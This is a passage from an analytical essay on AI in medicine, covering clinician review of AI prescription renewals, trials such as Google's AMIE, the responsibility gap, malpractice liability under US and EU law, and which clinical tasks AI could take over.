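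Patients could still be safer. If errors fell from 20 to 5 and the doctor's catch rate halved to 30%, between 3 and 4 errors would get through, compared with 8 before. Care would improve because the software made fewer errors, even though the doctor's review had become less meaningful. The doctor might also take the blame for errors she had little chance of noticing.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Medical Economics reports that people distrust and override algorithms in roughly 75% of studies on the subject, even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate, and that highly trained experts do so most. If the doctor wrongly changes just 1% of the sound renewals, she adds about 10 errors in each row of the table. With 20 faulty renewals, she removes 12 errors and adds 10. With five, she removes three and adds 10, so the patients would have been better off without her review. The break-even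 point is about 16 faulty renewals in 1,000. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but needlessly switching someone to another blood pressure drug is usually a nuisance, while missing a dangerous interaction could kill the patient. Still, a clinic that counts only the errors its reviewers catch will overestimate how much the review helps.

The clinic could instead use the 8 hours to review fewer renewals more carefully. Suppose a simple rule picks out 100 of the 1,000 because the patient has sent a message, has a new test result or has changed dose, and AI handles the other 900 autonomously. If the 100 include 15 of the 20 errors, and the doctor gives each renewal five minutes and catches 90% of the errors, she stops 13 or 14 rather than 12. The benefit depends on the rule. If the 100 included only ten of the errors, she would stop nine, fewer than by skimming all 1,000.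 Utah's pilot instead changes the kind of review from one phase to the next.

### Who answers first

Clinics can also change what the doctor sees before she makes up her mind.

| Arrangement | What happens to the lisinopril renewal |
|---|---|
| The clinician answers first | The doctor reads the record and chooses. The software then shows its recommendation, and she can change her mind. |
| AI answers first | The software shows its recommendation. The doctor reads the record and chooses. |
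| AI responds only when it disagrees | The doctor writes the order. The software interrupts only if its own answer differs. |
| AI takes the history | The software asks the patient how he has been but gives no advice. The doctor sees the conversation and a draft reply, which she can change, approve or reject. |

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the first two arrangements. Seventy US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case, compare its analysis with the doctor's and criticise both. Forty-three of the doctors used the usual references and committed to an answer before consulting the AI, while the other 27 saw its analysis from the start.

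Doctors scored 75% on average with the usual references, 82% when they added AI as a second opinion and 85% when AI went first. The difference between the two orders was too small to be reliable. But doctors who saw AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient. They also spent slightly less time per case, 631 seconds against 688, though this difference was reliable only after the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed instructions.

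That is weaker evidence against making doctors commit to a view first than it seems, because the software was very good at these cases. It averaged 87% on its own, and nobody had planted errors. When advice is nearly always right, an arrangement that makes people follow it more will raise their scores. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that physicians deferred more to AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. Such deference would have sharply lowered the scores of the doctors in Pakistan on the sabotaged cases. A fair comparison of the two orders would need cases in which AI is wrong about as often as it is in practice.

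Consulting AI can make doctors' decisions worse even when they answer first. In the trial, it improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and worsened them in 12. Some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look at the case, since the trial had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI.

Unexpectedly, the doctors' answers influenced the AI's. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case, though it had instructions to analyse the case independently. Everett and colleagues later examined 58 cases. The AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases where she had gone first, and in 3% of the others. This undermines Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, which lets a doctor go ahead if AI agrees with her, because the AI's agreement may result from having seen her answer. A software designer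 can easily fix this by having the program store its analysis before the doctor enters hers and reveal it afterwards.

### Software that responds only when it disagrees

An older idea is to have the doctor do the work and the software check it for mistakes. The doctor forms a view in every case, and she loses no time when the software has nothing to add. But this doesn't save her any time either, because she still has to read the record and write the order.

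Its main weakness is false alarms. Suppose a doctor writes 1,000 renewals and gets 20 wrong, and the software flags 60% of her errors and 5% of her sound orders. She receives 61 warnings, 49 of them mistaken. A doctor who learns that four warnings in five are wrong will soon dismiss them by habit. Clinicians already do this with simpler programs. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found in a 2006 review that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts.

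The absence of a warning can also mislead people. In Skitka's flight simulations, students with an aid that usually announced events missed far more of the events it failed to announce than students without one. A doctor who is used to being warned about her errors might likewise take silence to mean that the renewal is safe.

### AI that takes the history and withholds advice

Google has tested a system in which AI interviews patients and a doctor decides what to tell them. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes an adapted version of AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical conversations. AMIE interviews the patient by text until it has enough information for a diagnosis. A second program checks each message before it goes out and rewrites any that contains individual medical advice. AMIE then drafts a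 clinical note and a message to the patient with a proposed diagnosis and plan. A physician sees these beside the full conversation, edits them and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers tested the arrangement with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor played the same scenario with AMIE, with a primary care doctor with only a few years in practice, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the clinicians had to withhold advice. More experienced doctors then reviewed all the notes without knowing who or what had written them.

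By an automated rating, AMIE ranked the right diagnosis first in 81.7% of scenarios, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 63.3%, and the doctors in 53.3%. The reviewers approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Reviewing took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation, though that figure comes from a comparison with an earlier study, and AMIE's long notes took slightly longer to review than the ones people had written. Comparing AMIE with the human clinicians also puts the clinicians at a disadvantage, because they had never worked under such a rule and had no training for it. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using the comparison to judge how well they practise.

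The physicians' review did not reliably improve AMIE's work. Independent doctors compared the diagnoses before and after editing, and judged that the edits had improved them in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worsened them in 13. Yet the reviewers believed that around 40% of the sections they read needed editing for a clinically important reason. Good notes have more room to get worse than to improve, which may partly explain the ratings. The edits also did useful things that the ratings captured poorly, such as advising more urgent care or removing details that AMIE had made up. In one scenario, AMIE left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A reviewer could catch that omission by reading the conversation.

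These physicians could read everything the patient had written, had the skill to judge it, and could refuse to send the message, which is most of what a real check requires. But they saw the proposed diagnosis before forming their own. Google could test whether forming an independent view first makes the edits more useful by hiding the proposed diagnosis until physicians have read the conversation and written down their own. This would use up some of the time saved.

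None of these trials measured whether the doctors felt the decisions were theirs. The AMIE reviewers were told to act as if they would be responsible for the outcome, which doesn't show whether they felt responsible. They also didn't know whether software or a person had taken the history, so the study can't show how they would have treated notes they knew came from AI. In interviews afterwards, reviewers said they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient themselves. Asking the man on lisinopril when his cough began would take a minute, and his answer might settle whether to renew the drug.

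## Who answers when AI has contributed to harm?

The man on lisinopril was miserable with a dry cough, but a court would probably award him little for it. Suppose his message had said that his lips swelled one night and were normal by morning. That can be an early sign of angioedema, a rare reaction to ACE inhibitors such as lisinopril. A doctor who learns of it should stop the drug, because the next swelling could close the man's airway. But the renewal program doesn't use patients' messages, and the doctor approves the renewal without reading it, along with 39 others. Three weeks later the man's tongue swells, and he spends four days on a ventilator.

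The doctor, the clinic that bought the program, and the company that made it each had a part in the harm. Some philosophers worry that AI will leave nobody responsible for such harm, while other writers worry that the person closest to the patient will take the blame for everyone. Both can happen in one case, because people who can't find the right person to hold responsible often blame the nearest one instead.

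### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004, with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can know how it will behave and can control it.
2. A machine that learns from data can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user can predict or control.
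3. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning machines do.

Matthias thought society would have to live with the gap or stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic.

The case of the swollen lips doesn't yet leave a responsibility gap, because the company knew that its program ignored messages, the clinic could have asked, and the doctor could have opened the record. For Matthias's argument to apply, the error has to come from something the program learned. Suppose the program did read messages, but its training data linked swollen lips mostly with food allergies, so it left the episode out of the summary that the doctor read. If the company had tested the program on thousands of renewals without finding this flaw, and the clinic had checked the tests, it would be much harder to name anyone who did wrong.

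Even so, the first premise is too strict. A doctor who prescribes penicillin can't predict which patient will react badly, but she is responsible for taking the risk. The company is likewise responsible, because it sold its program knowing that it would get some renewals wrong. If the risk was worth taking and everybody was careful, then nobody deserves blame, and medicine has always had accidents like that. AI adds a kind of accident that looks like negligence. If a human assistant had read about the swollen lips and left them out, her colleagues could blame her for the mistake, but nobody can sensibly blame the program. Some of the responsibility gap that Matthias described therefore remains, though it is narrower than he claimed.

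Daniel Tigard replied in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people already hold one another responsible in several ways, which are flexible enough for new technology. He drew on Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility. After the swelling, the patient can ask the doctor why she approved the renewal, ask the clinic why it gave her forty to approve between appointments, and demand that the company change its program. All of them can respond, even in the version where nobody was careless.

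The doctor can truthfully claim to have relied on the clinic's choice of software, the clinic on the company's tests, and the company on the doctor's review. The patient may hear three reasonable explanations and find nobody willing to answer for the harm as a whole. Tigard is right that people have the means to hold someone responsible, but those means work much better if the clinic has decided beforehand who must explain the program's errors.

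John Danaher argued in 2022 that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Many moral choices are tragic, in that no option satisfies all the competing considerations. People cope by telling themselves that the choice was easy, by handing it to someone else, or by choosing and living with it. Handing the choice to another person moves the burden onto that person. A machine feels no burden, so Danaher thinks that delegating to machines could spare people some of it, provided they accept that nobody will be fully responsible for the result.

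His argument doesn't help with the swollen lips, because other drugs for blood pressure exist and stopping this one would have done the patient very little harm. The program missed a right answer. Deciding which of two patients gets the last intensive care bed would be a tragic choice. But somebody has to tell the software how to weigh a better chance of survival against more years of life, and that person makes the tragic choice for every later patient. Hospitals can also relieve the doctor at the bedside of such choices without AI. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many US hospitals planned for triage committees to allocate ventilators if they ran short. This was partly to spare the doctors treating the patients, and a family could still ask the committee for its reasons.

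### How the nearest person takes the blame

In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. She argued that this person protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but years of automation had left them little practice at flying by hand at that altitude.

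Tom Lawton, a British intensive care doctor, and his colleagues made the same point about the law in 2024. They warned that clinicians could become "liability sinks", absorbing liability for AI's errors. This could happen because lawyers know how to bring a case against a doctor, whereas suing a software company involves getting hold of the program's design and proving what was wrong with it.

People consistently see physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators, according to Johns Hopkins researchers cited in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026). The researchers attribute this to an assumption that whoever operates the technology controls how it is used.

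The doctor with the forty renewals fits Elish's description only in part. She could have opened the record and found the message. But reading forty records would have taken hours, and the clinic gave her only the time between two appointments. She is to blame for approving what she hadn't read, and the clinic is also to blame because it relied on a review it gave her no time to do. If her licensing board disciplines her and the clinic changes nothing, she will have served as a crumple zone for the clinic, even though she did something wrong.

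### How courts divide the cost

In the United States, the patient would probably start with a malpractice claim against the doctor. He would have to show that she owed him a duty of care, that her care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent family doctor, that this caused his injury, and that he suffered a loss. Expert witnesses tell the jury what a competent doctor would have done. Few experts would defend approving a renewal without reading it, though her lawyer might find some to testify that most busy doctors now do it. The standard can change as medical practice changes. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) says the standard may come to include using AI, in which case doctors might have to defend working without it.

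If the clinic employs the doctor, it is generally liable for her negligence. In many states a hospital can also be liable for its own carelessness, such as choosing unsuitable equipment.

To hold the company liable, the patient would have to show that the program's design was defective or its warnings inadequate. US courts have disagreed about whether software counts as a product in such claims. They usually let makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices meet their duty to warn patients by warning the patients' doctors instead. A sentence in the manual, "This program does not use patient messages", might therefore protect the company even if the doctor had never seen the manual.

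Contracts can shift more of the cost to the doctor. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Clinics and vendors also negotiate indemnification clauses, in which one side promises to cover the other's losses if a patient sues. *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, by the US law firm ArentFox Schiff, warns that vendors may resist making such promises broad. A large hospital can bargain over these clauses, but a small practice may have to accept the vendor's terms or go without the software.

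US courts may be becoming more willing to hold AI developers responsible for harm. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI bear responsibility for what it does. But he was speaking of AI in general, and there are still few malpractice precedents in fields such as radiology.

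In the European Union, national law governs claims against doctors and hospitals, while EU law sets common rules on defective products. A revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, is due to cover products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by that date. It improves the patient's position against the company in several ways:

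- It states that software, including AI, is a product.
- The patient has to prove that the program was defective and that the defect harmed him, but not that the company was careless.
- A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. The court can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that it is likely.
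- The company can't use a contract to exclude its liability to him.
- The doctor's carelessness doesn't reduce what the company owes him, though the company may be able to recover some of the money from her or the clinic.

An agreement like the one in Alabama would therefore not defeat a patient's claim under the directive. The European Commission withdrew a companion proposal on AI and fault-based claims in 2025, so patients who sue a doctor or clinic for carelessness still depend on national law.

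The difference can be large. If the patient's losses come to $400,000, a US jury might put 50% of the fault on the doctor, 20% on the clinic and 30% on the company. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the patient would get $280,000 if the company were bankrupt. Under the directive, he could claim the full $400,000 from the company if it were solvent, whatever the doctor's share of the fault.

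Neither system makes clear when a program that is usually right counts as defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect. If the program gets five renewals in 1,000 wrong and doctors get 20 wrong, an injured patient can easily show that the program made a mistake in his case, but it is harder to show that people were entitled to expect better. If the court finds no defect, and the doctor and the clinic were careful, he bears the loss himself. New Zealand avoids this with a public scheme that compensates injuries from treatment without requiring proof of fault. The scheme helps the patient pay his bills, but it doesn't by itself get him an explanation.

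### What mock jurors decide

In 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer published an early experiment on juries and medical AI. They gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories in which AI advised a doctor on treatment and the patient came to harm. The AI recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor either followed or rejected its advice. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged doctors who followed the advice less harshly than doctors who rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, doctors gained no similar protection by rejecting the advice and providing standard care.

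In a 2025 paper in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues had 1,334 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed an abnormality on a scan. It was either a brain bleed, which left the patient with irreversible brain damage, or a lung cancer, from which the patient died. When AI had flagged the abnormality, Bettelheim reports, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. When the AI had missed it too, the figures were 50% and 63.5%, according to the paper. Overruling a correct warning thus raised the share of jurors siding with the patient by about 23 percentage points in the brain bleed case and 15 in the cancer case.

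Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when the researchers told them how often the AI was wrong. This information should matter. Suppose 20 scans in 1,000 contain a bleed, and the software flags 90% of those and 5% of the normal scans. It produces 18 correct warnings and 49 false ones, so the radiologist ought to overrule nearly three warnings in four. Jurors see only the warning she was wrong to dismiss, because a patient without a bleed has no reason to sue over a false alarm she rightly ignored.

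It is less clear that AI has anything to do with the jurors' reaction. In Leib and colleagues' experiment, evaluators punished people about equally for ignoring good advice, whether it came from a person or from AI, so jurors might be just as severe with a radiologist who had overruled a colleague. To test this, researchers would need to add a group in which another radiologist, instead of AI, had flagged the scan.

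The percentages are a poor guide to a doctor's chance of losing a real case. Mock jurors read a short description, whereas real ones hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. Most malpractice claims also end without a trial. The differences between groups are more informative, because only the AI's role varied. Those differences could affect patients even if no such case reached a jury, because lawyers settle claims based on what they expect a jury to do. Bernstein worries that doctors will practise defensively and order scans they consider unnecessary rather than contradict the software.

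Radiologists may be able to protect themselves better by double-checking the AI's results, which Bernstein's group found could reduce the risk of losing a malpractice case. But double-checking takes time, and hospitals buy the software partly to save time.

### The medical boards and the American Medical Association

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license and discipline US doctors. Its main statement on the subject, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), calls the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and accountable for any resulting harm. This is partly because the doctor is the only party to the error whom the boards can hold to account, as they have no authority over software companies. JD Supra describes the report as nonbinding guidance, though the boards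 adopted it through their delegates.

The FSMB expects doctors to give reasons whether they follow or reject an AI's advice. A doctor who follows it without a rationale may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. If doctors reject the advice, they should record why, and the reason should generally be that following it would not have met the standard of care. The FSMB also considers it a violation of professional duty to fail to apply any human judgement to an AI output. Under these rules, the doctor with the forty renewals would have been at fault even if all forty patients had stayed well.

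The guidance is less convincing on opaque AI. The FSMB doesn't want boards to forbid such software, but expects doctors to offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output. That may be impossible for a complex risk score, and a doctor who tried might make up a plausible story. Citing the software's track record would be more honest.

The American Medical Association (AMA) is more concerned with who pays. In October 2026 it proposed a framework for liability. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems and challenges vendors' indemnification clauses. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA's House of Delegates adopted a policy on 9 November. The AMA will now lobby for laws that put the policy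 into effect and also require AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose how well their products perform.

| | FSMB, 2024 | AMA, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor follows AI and the patient comes to harm | The doctor is accountable and must give a rationale. | The vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable if the product was defective. |
| The doctor declines AI's advice | She should record her reasons and be ready to defend them. | The law should protect her from liability for declining. |
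| An employer supplies or requires the AI | The doctor remains responsible, as Law360 reads the report. | An organisation that requires a product should be responsible for harm from its errors. |

The two positions conflict less than they appear to in the table, because the FSMB is addressing accountability to a licensing board, while the AMA is addressing liability. The AMA also accepts that doctors are accountable. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* describes a framework the AMA wrote with the Digital Medicine Society, under which physicians remain ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect the patient's goals.

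The AMA's case is strongest where the doctor has no choice. It gives the example of a plausible recommendation that is based on incomplete laboratory results and that the physician can't verify. If her hospital also requires her to use the software, holding her liable for the error would make her the liability sink that Lawton and colleagues described.

Its proposal to protect doctors who decline AI's advice would offset the bias that Bernstein found, but it could easily protect careless doctors too. A radiologist who studies the scan and concludes that the AI's warning of a brain bleed is false deserves protection, but one who dismisses the warning without looking does not. Legislators could limit protection to doctors who recorded a clinical reason at the time, which the FSMB already recommends.

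The AMA also wants protection for physicians who use AI products as intended, but how much this protects them depends on who defines the intended use. A company could write that a clinician must independently review every renewal against the full record. The doctor who approved forty unread would then have misused the product and lost her protection, as would nearly every other doctor who used the program at the speed the clinic bought it for. A law that shifted liability to makers would have to consider how people can realistically use a product. Otherwise, makers could shift liability back to doctors by adding such a requirement to the manual.

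On 12 November 2026, the AMA and FSMB published the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability for AI in medicine. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (2026) lists the themes as modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce. The boards may soon revise their own position too, since a new FSMB workgroup is to draft recommendations or model guidelines on AI (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026).

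### Whether doctors would care less if makers paid

If software companies paid for their programs' errors, doctors might leave it to the companies to catch those errors. But insurers or employers already pay most malpractice claims against doctors. A claim still hurts a doctor even when she doesn't pay it, because it can last for years and because US insurers must report any payment made on her behalf to a national data bank that hospitals consult before they let a doctor practise there.

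The best evidence on whether the threat of a lawsuit makes doctors more careful comes from US military hospitals. Active-duty patients there could not sue for malpractice, but family members treated there could. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber reported in 2019 that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. If fear of lawsuits were the main thing keeping doctors careful, the patients who couldn't sue should have fared worse. But the study didn't measure how responsible the doctors felt, and it didn't involve AI. Missing one message out of forty might also do too little harm, too rarely, to show up in such figures.

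Relief from liability could even help a doctor take responsibility. She can more easily tell a patient "I didn't read your message" when the admission won't be the main evidence against her. She also has less reason to follow advice she thinks is wrong. But a doctor who learns that the company always pays might start to see every error as the company's. If any state changes its law this way, researchers could compare how doctors check the AI's work before and after the change.

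Lawsuits are a poor way to make doctors read records. They come long after the decision and only when something has gone wrong, so they do not meet the conditions under which Lerner and Tetlock found that accountability improves judgement. Patients would therefore probably lose little if companies paid more of the compensation. The FSMB's demand for a rationale comes closer to meeting those conditions, although a board that waits for complaints will also mostly see cases that ended badly.

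A sensible way to divide the cost would be by what each party could have done to prevent the harm. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the AMA's guidance on AI agents, released in October, assigns accountability by authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. By those criteria, the company should pay a large share of the cost of the patient's swollen tongue, because it knew that its program ignored messages and could have fixed this for every clinic at once. The clinic should also pay, because it gave a doctor forty renewals and no time to read them. The doctor would still have to tell the patient that his message was in the record and that she had approved the drug without opening the message.

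## Which clinical tasks could AI take over, and which should stay with people?

A fair division of liability would compensate the man with the swollen tongue, but it wouldn't settle whether his clinic should have let software prepare the prescription. Most proposals for where to draw the line start from the nature of the task. For example, a clinician can correct a bad note more easily than a bad operation, and most people would rather hear about a tumour from a person than from a program. Six features come up repeatedly, and all of them affect who could answer for a mistake, but a line based on any one of them puts some tasks on the wrong side. Together they favour giving AI much of the routine reading and renewing, while people keep the choices that depend on what a patient wants. The patient has a much stronger claim to make those choices than the doctor does.

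### Six features of a task

The more harm a mistake can do, the stronger a patient's claim to an explanation from somebody who considered his case. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026) puts severity first among the triggers for extra checking that it proposes for hospitals. But severity alone doesn't measure how often mistakes happen or whether a person would make fewer. A missed cancer can kill, but that is no reason to stop software from reading scans if it misses fewer cancers than radiologists do.

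Accountability includes putting things right, so a task needs less checking in advance if someone could still steer the patient's care back to safety after a mistake. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) calls this recoverability, and shows that it can be lost even when a clinician could reverse every step. In one example, a patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner that requires regular blood tests, and is travelling when a test falls due. AI postpones the test, continues the usual dose, tells him that his last result was fine and closes the task. Each step is reversible, but closing the task may have removed the only reminder, and if nobody has the job of arranging the test, he could bleed before anyone notices. Conversely, some irreversible actions do little harm, such as removing a mole that proves benign.

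Clinicians can't take full responsibility for an output they have no way to judge, so it matters whether they can check it. But people don't always check even when they can. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors who assess skin conditions each worked through 16 questions with a language model that cited its sources. The invitation didn't mention that some of the answers and citations were wrong. According to the paper, the model made the doctors more accurate but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have.

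Some choices have no answer that suits every patient. A clinician who makes one has to explain why it was right for this patient, and she can't do that by citing the software's average accuracy. But nearly every clinical decision involves values to some degree, so a rule that barred AI from all such decisions would stop it from renewing the choir singer's lisinopril even while he was well.

The relationship between patient and clinician can also be part of the care. In *The Most Important Thing AI Can't Do in Medicine*, Chida (2026) recalls that as a medical student she saw a woman with stomach pain and constipation and suspected irritable bowel syndrome. Her supervisor asked the same questions, noticed that the woman was looking at the floor and told her gently that she seemed worried. The woman's sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer. They talked for 15 minutes, and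 the woman left visibly calmer. The likely diagnosis hadn't changed, so the student would have received full marks for accuracy. But she hadn't noticed the woman's worry, which shows that reserving such tasks for people doesn't guarantee they will be done well.

Finally, software tends to make more mistakes with patients who differ from those in its training data. Someone has to recognise these patients, though doctors also miss rare diseases. The risk depends on both how often such patients appear and whether they are recognised. Software that receives an unusual case every day and passes each one to a doctor may be safer than software that receives one a year and treats it as ordinary.

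Pan and colleagues also name bias as a risk. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, compared language models with practising physicians on more than 6,000 triage scenarios. Changes in gender and tone that should have made no clinical difference affected the models' recommendations more than the physicians'. A hospital could find such a pattern by testing the software on many cases, but a doctor could hardly detect it from one recommendation at a time.

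### Eight tasks compared

The table applies the six features to eight tasks. The last column uses the positions that AI can hold, from drafting to acting alone.

| Task | Main harm from an error | Can someone put it right? | Can someone check it? | Patient's values | Relationship | Unusual cases | Position AI could hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the visit note | Later doctors rely on a false statement | Yes, if they notice | Easily, if they were there | Minor | Minor | Few | It drafts |
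| Sorting patients by urgency | A very sick patient waits | Sometimes too late | By assessing the patient | Minor | Minor | Frequent | It moves patients up alone, but down only after prior review |
| Reading a screening image | A missed cancer | Partly, at the next screening | Yes, with a second reader | Minor | None | Rare | It acts with later review on the lowest-risk images |
| Renewing a prescription | Depends on the drug | Usually | Yes, against the record | Minor until side effects appear | Minor | Few, often with warning signs | It acts with later review for stable patients on low-risk drugs |
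| Making a new diagnosis | Wrong or late treatment | Depends on the disease | Partly, through tests | Some | Often important | Frequent | It advises |
| Choosing between cancer treatments | Lasting harm or death | Seldom | Partly | Decisive | Important | Frequent | It advises |
| Telling a patient bad news | Distress and lost trust | Not fully | By listening to the patient | Important | Central | Frequent | It drafts an explanation, and a person does the telling |
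| Withdrawing life support | An avoidable death | No | Partly, for the prognosis | Decisive | Central | Frequent | It advises on the prognosis |

The last column is a judgement based on the features, and a hospital with different patients could reasonably disagree. Pan and colleagues offer a similar table as an illustration, and they haven't tested theirs either. They would let AI schedule follow-up visits and help sort low-risk referrals under fixed rules, but never let it make a final diagnosis, select a treatment or withhold urgent care. They also expect tasks to move between categories, as the lisinopril renewal does once the patient reports a cough.

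Sorting patients has a split entry because the two possible errors have such different consequences. If AI wrongly moves a patient up the queue, somebody else waits longer, but a patient wrongly moved down may die in the waiting room. The split would still fail if the software marked nearly everyone as urgent, and Gourabathina and colleagues found that language models were more likely than physicians to recommend unnecessary care. A high completion rate is also a poor sign that AI sorts patients well. Liu and Liu cite a benchmark on which AI agents completed 93% to 100% of tasks but scored 32% to 88% for triage quality.

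### Reading a screening image

Reading mammograms, the breast X-rays used to look for cancer, is one of the strongest cases for letting AI act without a doctor's approval. The woman usually doesn't meet the radiologist, her values don't affect whether the image shows a tumour, and anyone can look at the image again later.

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial, which included more than 105,000 women, compared this with having software score each scan first. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest scores. Kristina Lång's group at Lund University reported in 2025 that screening with the software found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and took 44% fewer readings by radiologists. Some of the extra cancers might never have harmed the women. A radiologist still looked at every scan, so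 the trial can't show what would happen if none did.

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, of whom 60 have cancer. The software puts 5,000 of their scans in its lowest-risk group, including scans from three women with cancer. A radiologist who spends one minute on each of these scans needs about 83 hours. If she finds two of the three cancers and wrongly recalls 1% of the healthy women, each cancer she finds takes about 42 hours of work and comes with 25 needless recalls. Many people would accept that in a country with plenty of radiologists. Where women wait months for a biopsy, she could probably do more good by spending the 83 hours on biopsies.

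It is hard to know what to tell a woman whose cancer the software missed. No radiologist looked at her scan, so none can explain why it seemed normal. Someone from the screening programme can explain why the programme trusted the software and how it chose the cut-off. That explains the policy rather than her scan, but it may be a better answer than she would get from a radiologist who looked at the scan for a few seconds and no longer remembers it.

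Software can also repeat the same error across many scans, whereas a tired radiologist usually misses only an occasional cancer. If the programme buys new X-ray machines and the software reads their images badly, it could miss the same kind of cancer in every woman who has it, and the errors might go unnoticed until the tumours were large enough to feel. So the programme would have to keep some radiologists reading a sample of the scans that AI had cleared. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* notes that only a limited number of tools have shown, in real use, that they might automate the reading of screening images. The next step would be a trial in which AI alone cleared the lowest-risk scans. A radiologist should still decide whom to recall, because a recall can lead to a biopsy and weeks of fear.

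### Telling a patient bad news

Telling a woman she has cancer seems like the last task AI should take over. TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, considers delivering a grave prognosis an irreplaceable human skill.

But many US patients already read such news on a screen. Since 2021, federal rules have generally required doctors and hospitals to release test results without delay, so a patient may read her biopsy report before her doctor does. Bryan Steitz and his colleagues surveyed more than 8,000 people who had looked up results online, and reported in 2023 that about 96% wanted to keep receiving them immediately, even before a clinician had reviewed them. Most of these people weren't learning that they had cancer, and people who dislike online results were less likely to be in the survey.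 Still, the finding makes it hard to insist that a doctor must always break the news first.

Once she has the result, she needs someone to check what she has understood and notice when she stops listening. She may also need someone to promise to see her through the treatment, and only a person who will be there can do that. AI could explain the biopsy report when clinics are closed, and it might also help with the wording. *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) compared written medical answers by doctors and language models. Without special instructions, the models weren't consistently clearer than the doctors or better at matching the emotional tone, but patients tended to prefer answers that people and AI had rewritten together. Written answers are a limited guide to talking with a patient who may start to cry.

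The person doesn't have to be a doctor. In *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, the oncologist Vinay Prasad suggests that long talks about the end of life take up 5% of an oncologist's week. He adds that a palliative care doctor, a nurse or even a medical student could do some of the consoling. A nurse who will see the woman at every treatment may be better placed to make the promise than a surgeon she will meet twice. The next question is usually whether the cancer is curable. The nurse will need help answering it, and AI could help her prepare. A patient who would rather read the result alone should be free to do so.

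### The argument that people must make value-laden choices

A man with early prostate cancer can often choose between surgery, radiotherapy and regular monitoring. In a British trial of 1,643 men, about 3% died of the cancer within 15 years, with little difference between the three. Surgery was more likely to leave men leaking urine, radiotherapy caused more bowel trouble, and the cancer spread in more of the men who began with monitoring. These figures can't tell a particular man what to choose, because he may mind one of these outcomes far more than his neighbour would. Cases like his give rise to an argument for keeping some decisions human:

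1. Some clinical choices have no answer that is right for every patient, because patients care about the outcomes to different degrees.
2. Whoever makes such a choice must understand what the outcomes would mean to the patient and be able to answer to him for it.
3. AI can do neither.
4. So a human being must make these choices.

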